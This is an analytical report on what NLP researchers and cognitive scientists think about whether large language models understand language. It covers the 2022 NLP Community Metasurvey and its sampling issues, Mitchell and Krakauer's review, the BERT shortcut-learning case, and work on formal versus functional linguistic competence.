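# What NLP researchers and cognitive scientists think about understanding and mind in large language models

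## The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, made up of billions of adjustable numbers, that is trained to predict missing or next words in text. In training, a program hides a word in a passage, has the network guess it, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word a likelier guess next time. The program repeats this over much of the web and large collections of books. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe the result as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. When a user types a prompt, the model calculates what is most likely to come next and outputs it, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains.

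Nobody programs the meanings of words into a large language model, yet it can hold a conversation and produce what looks like reasoning. This raises the question of whether it understands any of what it says. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that the answer matters in practice because it affects how far people can trust machines to drive cars, diagnose diseases or teach children.

Evidence about what researchers think comes from questionnaires and reviews. A questionnaire asks respondents fixed questions and counts the answers. A review, such as Mitchell and Krakauer's (published in final form in 2023), summarizes and weighs published arguments and findings without polling anyone. Only a questionnaire can show how common a view is, but questionnaires have well-known weaknesses. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025)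 list low response rates, misunderstood questions, inaccurate self-reports and answers given in bad faith.

### A field that polled itself

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language, and LLMs grew partly out of it. By 2022, NLP researchers had been arguing about LLMs for at least two years. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, one of 19 researchers Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed about the period, called these disputes the "understanding wars". One side held that a model trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. Julian Michael, then a PhD student at the University of Washington, disagreed and had written a paper-length blog post against the best-known version of that argument. In 2022 he and ten colleagues surveyed the field.

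In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) reported the results of this survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey. They asked NLP researchers for their own views and for their estimates of their colleagues' views. A researcher who misjudges what colleagues think may spend pages defending a position that most of them already accept, or build an argument on a premise that half of them reject. They modeled the survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers had polled their own profession.

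The team brainstormed a long list of contested statements, voted on them, and kept roughly thirty. In February and March 2022 they tested these on about 26 people, mostly in US computer science and linguistics departments, and asked whether any statement seemed leading. They also chose pilot groups with different interests, some closer to AI ethics and some to machine learning. This was a sensible precaution because the lead author had publicly taken a side on one of the topics.

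Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to work out which side they were on. Someone whose answer was "depends, leaning negative" was to choose "weakly disagree". Those who could not place themselves at all could call the question ill-posed, say they were not informed enough, or decline to answer. The published percentages exclude these people and combine weak and firm answers, so 51% agreement means that 51% of those who took a side agreed or weakly agreed.

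Each group of statements ended with meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer. Respondents picked one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) for the share of the target group that would agree or weakly agree. Michael and colleagues calculated the average prediction by treating each choice as the midpoint of its band.

The metasurvey ran from May to June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records opinion from the time of GPT-3 and PaLM. Some researchers have since taken a much stronger position. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) says it is hard to maintain that today's most capable models do not understand language at all.

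### 480 responses, 327 analysed

Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, the field's main scholarly society), and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors and promised a $10 donation to charity for each completed survey. 480 people completed the survey.

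Every percentage in the paper refers to 327 of the 480 respondents. These were the active researchers the survey targeted, meaning people who had co-authored at least two papers in ACL venues in the previous three years. The team counted 6,323 such people worldwide using the ACL's publication archive, so the 327 make up about 5% of the target group.

Later accounts often misstate the sample size. Mitchell and Krakauer report the 51% figure on language understanding as a share of "480 people responding", but it is based on the 327 published authors, minus the few who took no side. The Decoder's news report on the results, *Where AI researchers agree*, also gives 480 participants and equates them with the 5%, though 480 would have been about 7.6%. Højer and colleagues give the correct number. The error doesn't change the percentage, but it makes the sample look almost 50% larger than it was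 and obscures that the result describes people with a recent publication record. The published analysis does not include the other 153 respondents' answers.

### What respondents agreed or disagreed with

Three statements dealt with language understanding. The most cited, numbered 4-1, is that "some" generative model that learns from nothing but text "could" come to understand language in a "non-trivial" way, provided it had enough data and computing power.

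The statement's wording makes it easier to agree with. "Some" means that one model would be enough. "Could" makes it a claim about possibility, with no limit on data or computing power. "Non-trivial" allows for understanding well short of a human's. A respondent who thought GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree if they thought a later text-only model might do better. The metasurvey had no statement about whether the models of 2022 understood language, so the result does not show that half of NLP researchers at the time thought they did.

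Taken literally, disagreement is the bolder position, because it means that no model trained only on text, however large, could understand language in any meaningful sense. Probably not everyone who disagreed meant that. Michael and colleagues suspect that respondents answered fast, and that some may have swapped a hard question for an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. An obvious candidate for the easier question is "Do I think these language models understand?"

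The paper's own shorthand for the statement, "LMs understand language", is misleading because it uses the present tense and omits the conditions. Respondents saw only the full sentence. The Decoder erred in the other direction by reporting that 49% "see no signs" of understanding, although the survey did not ask whether existing systems showed such signs.

Statement 4-2 is the same claim about a multimodal model, such as one also trained on images or on data from sensors and motors. Statement 4-3 is about whether researchers can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language from its scores on text-only tests.

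| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4-1: a text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| 4-2: a multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| 4-3: text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

The 16-point rise from the first row to the second is the metasurvey's closest measure of how much the restriction to text mattered. Lifting it changed the answer for at least about one respondent in six. A third of those who took a side did not think a model could understand language even with images and sensor data, so their objection must rest on something else, whether how these models learn or what the word "understand" requires.

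The drop to 36% is odder. If 51% think a text-only model could understand and only 36% think text-only tests could measure understanding, then at least 15% must think such a model could understand but that these tests couldn't measure it (assuming that roughly the same people took a side on both questions). Michael and colleagues infer that some researchers think a model might learn to understand from text, but that nobody could verify this through text. That position is coherent, since a student might learn chemistry from books, but a written exam alone would not distinguish them from a student who had memorised past papers. It also fits the survey's other results, such as the 88% of respondents who said that the field put too much effort into optimising benchmark scores.

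On statement 4-1, the average prediction was within two points of the actual agreement of 51%, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knew the issue was controversial. They are probably right, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. As the paper acknowledges, respondents who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and on this statement such a guess would be close to correct. Across the whole questionnaire, average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Individual predictions were not especially accurate. In the preprint of the same paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported an average error of 20.9 points for respondents who were completely confident in their predictions and 18.5 points for those who were only slightly confident.

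Some research on the wisdom of crowds suggests that an answer is more likely to be correct when it is more popular than people expected, since the extra support may come from a well-informed minority. Applying this rule to the survey's meta-questions would slightly raise confidence in the multimodal statement (67% against a predicted 60%), lower it for the statement about text-only tests, and leave it unchanged for statement 4-1. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but do not treat it as a guide to the truth in their survey, and they say that a majority vote cannot settle these issues.

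### The undefined word

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined in the questionnaire because they thought any definition would either beg the question or impose a meaning that some respondents were sure to reject. They told people instead to answer according to how they thought the community *should* use the word. They handled artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks, in the same way.

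Many respondents complained in the comment boxes that the missing definition made the statements harder to answer, and said they would have preferred a fixed one. Yet only 3 to 5% used the option to call any of the three statements ill-posed.

Almost no respondents said the question was meaningless when given that option, which counts against the view that working researchers consider it so. But the low figure doesn't establish that those who answered meant the same thing by "understanding". One researcher might think understanding a sentence means being able to paraphrase it, draw inferences from it and answer questions about it, while another might think it also requires some experience of the things the sentence is about. They could agree on everything a future text-only model will be able to do and still disagree about statement 4-1. The 51% figure therefore reflects both what respondents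 expect of machines and how they prefer to use the word "understanding", and the data don't allow anyone to separate the two.

Asking the question both ways might have helped a little. Michael and colleagues considered showing a random half of the respondents a negated version of each statement, but decided against it, partly because it would have complicated the analysis. Their other reason was that the people who would attack an opinion are not always those who would defend its opposite. If so, a statement that no text-only model could ever understand language might not have drawn 49% agreement.

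### Optimists and pessimists

Each respondent answered all the sections, so Michael and colleagues could check which opinions went together. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (people rank in opposite orders on the two questions) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order on both). People who agreed with statement 4-1 were also more likely to think that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI (+0.42) and that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP (+0.30). They were less likely to think that some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax or word senses (−0.38), or that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35).

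The paper uses this pattern to describe two types of researcher, the "LM optimist" and the "LM pessimist". The optimist expects scaling to achieve a lot and perhaps lead to AGI. The pessimist thinks scaling gets too much attention and would look to linguistics and cognitive science instead.

The same paper warns against sorting people into these two camps. All of the correlations are weak to moderate. In a principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between people, the strongest dimension was enthusiasm for scale, but it explained only 11.7% of the variation. It took 34 dimensions to explain 80%.

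The simple percentages show the same pattern. Only 17% of respondents accepted the strong claim about scaling, while 51% agreed with statement 4-1, that a text-only model could understand language. Even if all of the 17% also agreed with 4-1, about two thirds of those who agreed with it must have rejected the scaling claim. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% would accept the scaling claim, which was the largest error in the whole metasurvey.

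Some of the clustering may also come from loyalty more than from reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, since respondents may recognise a statement as a known faction's slogan and answer accordingly. Liam Dugan, a PhD student who took the survey around the time of his first ACL conference, told Quanta Magazine that the results had let him see "the sides coalescing", although the paper's statistics show a less distinct division.

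### Who agreed, and who was missing

Men were more likely than women to agree with statement 4-1 (58% against 37%), and respondents living in the United States were more likely to agree than those in Europe (61% against 31%). Both gaps are statistically significant. Men were also more likely than women to agree that text-only tests can measure understanding (43% against 21%).

Michael and colleagues do not explain the gaps on understanding, and they compare respondents by one characteristic at a time, so the comparisons cannot show whether a factor such as subfield or seniority accounts for the gaps. Women were also much more likely than men to consider linguistic structure necessary (65% to 42%), which suggests that different research backgrounds play some part. The groups still overlap heavily. Living in the United States correlates with agreement with statement 4-1 at only +0.22, making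 it a weaker predictor than a respondent's view on linguistic structure. No demographic trait correlates with any answer more strongly than 0.25 in either direction.

Still, the regional gap of 30 points matters because the sample had the wrong mix of regions. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the ACL's members. Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of the respondents and 26% of the members; for China alone, the figures were 3% and 9%. The team noticed the shortage of Asian respondents while the metasurvey was running and tried to fix it by posting on WeChat and writing to authors in Asia, with little success. More than three quarters of the respondents used Twitter to follow the field, 73% worked or studied in academia, and senior people were probably overrepresented. Men made up 67% of the respondents and women 25%, which was close to the balance at an earlier ACL conference,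 so the gender gap is less of a worry for the overall figure.

A rough calculation shows how much the surplus of Americans could matter. It is this report's own arithmetic and does not come from Michael and colleagues. If 58% of the sample agreed at a rate of 61%, and the whole sample agreed at 51%, then the rate *x* among everyone else follows from

0.58 × 61 + 0.42 × *x* = 51, which gives *x* ≈ 37.2.

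Now give the two groups their shares of the ACL's membership instead:

0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37.2 ≈ 45.5.

So the 51% becomes about 46%. Treating Europe, which has 31% agreement and 29% of the membership, as a separate group changes the result by less than one percentage point.

The calculation assumes that the ACL's members resemble the published authors whom the metasurvey was meant to represent, that the 61% and the 51% leave out similar proportions of people who took no side, and that the respondents from each region were typical of researchers there. The last assumption is the hardest to believe, because a few dozen people represent all of Asia. Michael and colleagues declined to reweight their results for similar reasons. They had no reliable profile of the target group and too few answers from the underrepresented regions, and they feared that correcting for the biases they could see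 would magnify others that they could not. The 46% therefore shows roughly how far one known skew could move the result, but it is no better an estimate than the 51%.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. A random sample of 327 people, split about evenly, has a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The metasurvey's sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. Even at 5.5 points, the range around 51% runs from about 45% to 57%, and the range around 46% from about 40% to 52%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result can distinguish a small majority from a small minority.

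## Mitchell and Krakauer's 2023 review of the debate

The metasurvey showed that NLP researchers disagreed about understanding, but not why. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist, set out the reasons in a review published in March 2023 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They surveyed publications, and the only poll they report is the metasurvey, with its 51% agreement. A few days later, Krakauer misleadingly said in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023) that they had "surveyed AI researchers". Mitchell described the review more accurately to the Santa Fe Institute, where they both work, saying that they had wanted to summarize "the different modes of discussions".

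### The arguments on each side

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, is the review's main example of someone who thinks LLMs understand. Conversations with LaMDA, a Google model trained for dialogue, convinced him that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) quote his more general claim that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He sees no reason to insist on a difference between a system that understands and one that only calculates if no observation could distinguish them.

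Mitchell and Krakauer also cite Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that LLMs probably capture important aspects of meaning because meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. Much of what "buying" means, for instance, lies in its links to money, sellers and ownership. On this view, a model could learn part of that meaning from text alone, because text contains many such links.

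The best-known opponents, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued in 2020 that training on text teaches a system the form of language but not its meaning, because meaning depends on something outside the text. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the point with the word "tickle". A model can use the word correctly, but understanding it means connecting it to a sensation, and the model has never felt one. The argument is more persuasive for "tickle" than for "felony" or "prime number", which people also learn largely through other words.

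The philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that no system could come close to human intelligence by learning only from language, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". Their objection does not rule out a machine that also learns from seeing and acting, so someone who accepted it could reject the metasurvey's statement about text-only models and still agree with the one about multimodal models.

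Sceptics also point to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that shows even slight signs of humanlike language. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot Eliza, which convinced people that it understood them even though it was very simple. The effect is a good reason to distrust impressions formed in conversation, including Agüera y Arcas's impression of LaMDA. But it explains how people could be wrong about a machine without showing that they are wrong about a particular one. It also doesn't affect evidence from test scores.

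### BERT and the word "not"

In 2022, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion adjustable numbers, often equalled or beat humans on standard collections of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that people who give these tests names such as "reading comprehension" are assuming that a high score requires humanlike understanding. Their counterexample, already a few years old, involved BERT, a much earlier Google model.

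The test was the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidates for the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

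In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times from different random starting points. Its best run scored within three percentage points of people with no training in the task. They then looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest predictor was "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When they removed the claims and reasons, which left no argument to understand, BERT still reached 71%.

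To eliminate these cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the warrant that was wrong is now right. Each warrant is correct once and incorrect once, so no word in it can favour either answer. With these copies added, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

| | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original test | 77% | 71% |
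| BERT, warrants only | 71% | 68% |
| BERT, balanced test | 53% | 50% |

*On the original test, untrained people averaged 80% and trained people 91%.*

Niven and Kao concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's success. One of their arguments is weak because they add up small gains between the best runs with different parts of the item removed, although the median runs show no such gains. The balanced test is much stronger evidence, at least about BERT as they trained it, on 1,210 examples full of misleading cues.

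Mitchell and Krakauer call this a straightforward case of shortcut learning, which means doing well on a test by exploiting accidental patterns in its data instead of using the ability the test is meant to measure. They add that researchers had found shortcuts in several other standard tests, that many more probably remain undetected, and that larger models can learn far subtler ones. They suggest that, for models as large as LLMs, any test might contain correlations that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding.

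The evidence doesn't establish that last step, because a shortcut in one test, or in several, does not show that there is one in every test. If any success could be due to an undetected shortcut, no score could count in favour of understanding, and the suggestion would be impossible to refute. A better approach, following Niven and Kao, is to propose a specific shortcut, remove it and see whether the score drops.

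Newer results are also harder to explain by cues of this kind. AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full solutions to new problems instead of choosing between two options that a stray word could give away. Mitchell acknowledges these medals in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, but also describes failures on much easier problems. In one experiment, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and several models did much worse. Such failures show that a model's skill is uneven, but it is less clear that they show the model understands nothing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that objections based on poor robustness do not decisively refute the view that LLMs have minds, and often assume what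 they set out to prove.

### Understanding as compressed causal models

Mitchell and Krakauer themselves think that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean mental models of things, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of what causes what, and they let people apply what they know to new cases, draw analogies, work out what would have happened otherwise, and test guesses by intervening in the world.

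In the Nautilus interview, Krakauer gave the example of a trolley rolling downhill towards a cat. A person who is asked what happens next pictures the scene and may ask about the friction or the wheels. Krakauer said that a person's language "sits on top of a physics model", and that GPT-4 had no such model.

The concepts must also be compressed, so that a small model explains a lot. The review's example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's theory of gravity. Each step described the planets' motion with simpler principles, and Newton's also identified gravity as the cause.

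Mitchell and Krakauer say that LLMs lack these abilities apart from "limited sparks", and that their command of grammar (formal competence) exceeds their ability to use language in the world (functional competence). They also admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, and that researchers still disagree about whether concepts are innate or learned and how far they depend on the body. This weakens the comparison, because it is difficult to show that a machine lacks something nobody can define exactly in people. The standard is also high for everyday human understanding, since many people who understand "the fridge is cold" could not explain how a fridge works.

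### Three questions

The review reduces the debate to three questions. One is whether talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error, meaning that it applies the concept to the wrong kind of thing. If understanding must connect words to physical, social or mental experience, and a model only connects words to other words, then no improvement in its answers would amount to understanding. Experiments can't settle this question, because the dispute is over what understanding requires.

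Another question is whether LLMs form something like human concepts without physical experience, and whether larger models form better ones. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside models, with mixed results so far. A network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) accept this as a possible example of a compressed model, but note a later claim that it was really a large "bag of heuristics". A system trained on taxi routes gives more reason for doubt. It predicted routes well, but Chen, Grimm and colleagues report in *Machine understanding* (2026) that its internal map contained impossible streets.

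Downes (2026) discusses a more favourable finding from Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz's paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Beckmann and Queloz argue that LLMs can form concepts, track the state of the world and grasp underlying principles, but do so through many mechanisms running in parallel, without the human preference for a single principle. If this is right, LLMs have a good part of what Mitchell and Krakauer describe, but without the compression.

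Finally, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether correlations on a huge scale could serve the same function as concepts if LLMs do not form concepts, and whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". Those terms would probably not fit if the correlations held up in new situations. Relying on the word "not" was a shortcut because it stopped working once Niven and Kao balanced the data. A set of correlations that kept working after every such change would be hard to distinguish from knowledge of the subject.

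Mitchell and Krakauer side with neither camp and conclude that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, which they compare to new species in a zoo, each suited to different problems. LLMs would do best on problems that need vast recorded knowledge, and people on problems where knowledge is limited and causes matter. They give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system with superhuman predictive ability and "alien" intuition. They also warn that psychological tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and they call for new tests.

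This conclusion usefully replaces a yes-or-no question with several that researchers can study. But it could also end the argument just by changing what counts as "understanding". Bender and Koller would be unlikely to accept that predicting text well is a "novel form" of understanding, since they deny that it is understanding at all.

### The reply to "just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, respond to the common objection that LLMs are "just" next-token predictors (a token is a word or piece of a word). They argue that a simple training goal need not produce a simple system. By the objection's reasoning, they say, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected them for reproductive success. Yet evolution produced creatures that think. Similarly, a model that has to predict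 what people write might do better by modelling their motives for writing it.

They concede that the ancestral environment may have been richer than online text, and so more likely to produce thinking. They also point out that it is often wrong to say models are trained "just" to predict text, because developers now train most models further with human feedback and rewards for correct answers, although prediction still uses most of the data and computing.

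Second, they criticize the claim that an LLM cannot think because it is "just a machine". They argue that this makes thinking human by definition, and that biologists learned a lot once they stopped assuming that only people have emotions and self-awareness. They accept that the Eliza effect is a danger, but also point to the opposite habit of treating human thought as too special to exist anywhere else.

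Hussain and colleagues successfully rebut the arguments they target, but those are the weaker ones. They explicitly exempt Bender and Koller, who say what LLMs lack and why, and they take no position on whether LLMs actually think. They also want clear empirical benchmarks to decide the matter, which raises the problem of shortcuts again.

### A definition based on answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham observe that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of understanding, and they propose one that depends only on how well a system answers questions. The tester chooses a subject, defines it by a set of questions, and scores each answer from 0 (ridiculous) to 1. With their example thresholds, a system understands the subject if

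average score ≥ 0.7 and probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ 0.001.

The second condition allows ordinary mistakes but almost no absurd ones. In 2024, they found that LLMs understood narrow subjects by this standard, such as the capitals of countries, but failed on broader ones. Even a system that gave no absurd answers would have to answer about 3,000 randomly chosen questions before a tester could be 95% confident that it met the threshold.

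Some people will object that answers are only evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements in a table and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with test performance must favour the table, but people who care about how the programs work will favour the equation. Adding questions about fall times that are not in the table would expose the difference, so a definition based on answers can handle this case if the questions are varied enough. It would still not satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires experience.

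### Mitchell and Krakauer since the review

Mitchell and David Krakauer are more sceptical in their 2025 paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer than they were in 2023. They distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it cannot adapt its rules to a new kind of problem. They define intelligence as solving many problems with a few compact ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to both gravity and electric charge. They sum this up as "less is more", and say that LLMs show emergent capability at best.

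The distinction is useful, but it makes efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. A model could solve every problem a mathematician can and still not count as intelligent if it used too many resources. Krakauer and colleagues also offer a more testable contrast. A spoken instruction can reorganise a person's neural representation of a task within minutes, whereas a monkey needs long training, and they say nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in an LLM.

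Mitchell's recent work is mostly about better tests. In an August 2026 podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. She gives as one cautionary example Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and discovered that the horse had been responding to his questioners' unintended movements.

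## Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues on language and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, is about the gap between a model's command of grammar and its ability to use language in the world, a gap that Mitchell and Krakauer mention only briefly. The review appeared as a preprint in January 2023, and the final version appeared in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024.

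Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues begin with people's habit of judging each other's minds by what they say, which usually works. Alan Turing relied on it in his 1950 test, in which a person must work out from conversation alone which of two partners is a machine. They think this habit leads to two fallacies. The first is the mistake of assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking, so fluent text proves knowledge and reasoning. The second is the mistake of assuming that anything bad at thinking must be bad at language, so a model that lacks common sense can't be a good model of human language.

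Each of these claims is the contrapositive of the other, so anyone who accepts one is committed to both. Enthusiasts tend to infer intelligence from fluent prose, while critics tend to infer from silly mistakes that the model never learned language.

### Formal and functional competence

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They also know many oddities. For example, English allows "a" with a plural noun if an adjective and a number come between them, so "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine but "a days" is wrong.

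Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as make a request, flatter someone or argue a case. It draws on four abilities that are not specific to language: formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling (keeping track of the people, things and events in a story or conversation) and social cognition.

For Mahowald and colleagues, formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence. General knowledge about the things words refer to belongs to functional competence. Their distinction therefore doesn't match Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning. It may also partly explain why NLP researchers split over the metasurvey's statement on understanding, since respondents could have had either kind of competence in mind.

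### The evidence from the brain

The case for separating language from thought rests on neuroscience. In a typical experiment, a person in an MRI scanner does a language task and then a mathematical one, and researchers compare which brain areas are active. A set of connected areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. This language network does not respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or work out what someone else is thinking.

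Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task requires. Brain damage provides better evidence of that. People with global aphasia, which is often caused by a stroke, can produce and understand a small set of words at most. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complex social situations. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures.

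The aphasia cases are strong evidence that an adult can reason without a working language system, but weaker evidence about how people learn to reason, because most of these patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that children whose access to language is delayed also develop social reasoning late. Other neuroscientists dispute parts of their account. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that some critics think it relies too heavily on brain imaging, and others question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

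### How well models had learned grammar

Futrell and Mahowald (2025) explain in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that you can't test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The early model GPT-2 gave "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence was about 64 times less likely because its words are rarer.

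Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect. The BLiMP test includes, for example, "Bert knew what many writers find" and the ungrammatical "Bert knew that many writers find". Mahowald and colleagues report that one model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time, compared with 89% for people. That model came from the BabyLM competition, which limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. The result weakens the objection that LLMs learn grammar only because they are trained on far more language than any child encounters.

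Models also do well on grammatical patterns that are hard to learn by counting neighbouring words. They usually choose "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", although the singular "cabinet" is much closer to the verb than "keys" is. They show some sensitivity to the construction in "Surprising though I know it may be", which occurred only 58 times in a collection of seven billion sentences.

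Mahowald and colleagues conclude that LLMs had come close to human level in formal competence, at least in English. They are more cautious about other languages, most of which have far less text to train on. Recognising a sentence as grammatical also did not guarantee that a model could interpret it correctly. Models could recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English, but when told that the syntax had improved, they had trouble inferring that the semantics had too.

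### Four functional abilities, as of 2023–2024

The review found that models performed much less consistently on functional competence. Its evidence for each ability comes from other researchers' tests of models up to GPT-4.

On formal reasoning, GPT-4 did well on arithmetic with small numbers but badly with large ones. The procedure for multiplying is the same for numbers of any length, so GPT-4 seems not to have learned it, although people doing mental arithmetic also make more mistakes with longer numbers.

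Models struggled with tests of common-sense knowledge about the world, particularly when researchers had removed the word patterns that models could use as shortcuts. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom write down what everybody already knows, so common sense is underrepresented in the training text.

In tests of situation modelling, models sometimes referred to things that the text had just ruled out, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, so a reader notices the mistake only by keeping track of what exists in the story.

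Social cognition caused the most controversy. In a standard test, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model has to predict where the absent character will look for it. Some researchers announced that LLMs had mastered such tasks. Others then added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move, and the models scored below chance, which suggests that they were giving the answer to the familiar version of the story.

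Mahowald and colleagues argue that predicting words teaches a model formal competence but appears not to be enough for functional competence, which often needed either extra training for the task or help from other programs, such as a calculator. But they accept that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text, because people put so much of their knowledge into words.

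### A reasoning result from October 2026

The arithmetic failures were well known when Mahowald and colleagues began. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from checking the proofs in his papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he says he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years.

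One such proof concerns 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, as in "A or B or not C". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods are faster, but as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the exponential time hypothesis of 1999 held that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every method needs time 2ᶜⁿ.

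The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October 2026, without human input and in 14 million tokens of output. The result has a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI independently reached a similar result.

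This is very different from multiplying large numbers badly. The model can't have copied the answer, since nobody had one, and a proof that merely sounds right does not pass a computer check. The 2024 review is out of date on what the best systems can do in formal reasoning. But the proof is no evidence about the other three abilities, since a system can prove theorems and still misjudge what a colleague believes.

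The result does not necessarily refute the review's main claim, which is about what models can learn from word prediction alone. Hanna and colleagues attribute the better reasoning of recent models to the intensive further training that developers give them after word prediction. Anthropic's statement on how the proof came about does not describe the Claude model's training, but if the model had this further training, Mahowald and colleagues would expect it to succeed. That would be weak support for their claim, because nearly all leading models get such training, so almost any success could be counted in its favour. A better test would use a model trained only on word prediction. If that model could reason equally well, the claim would be wrong.

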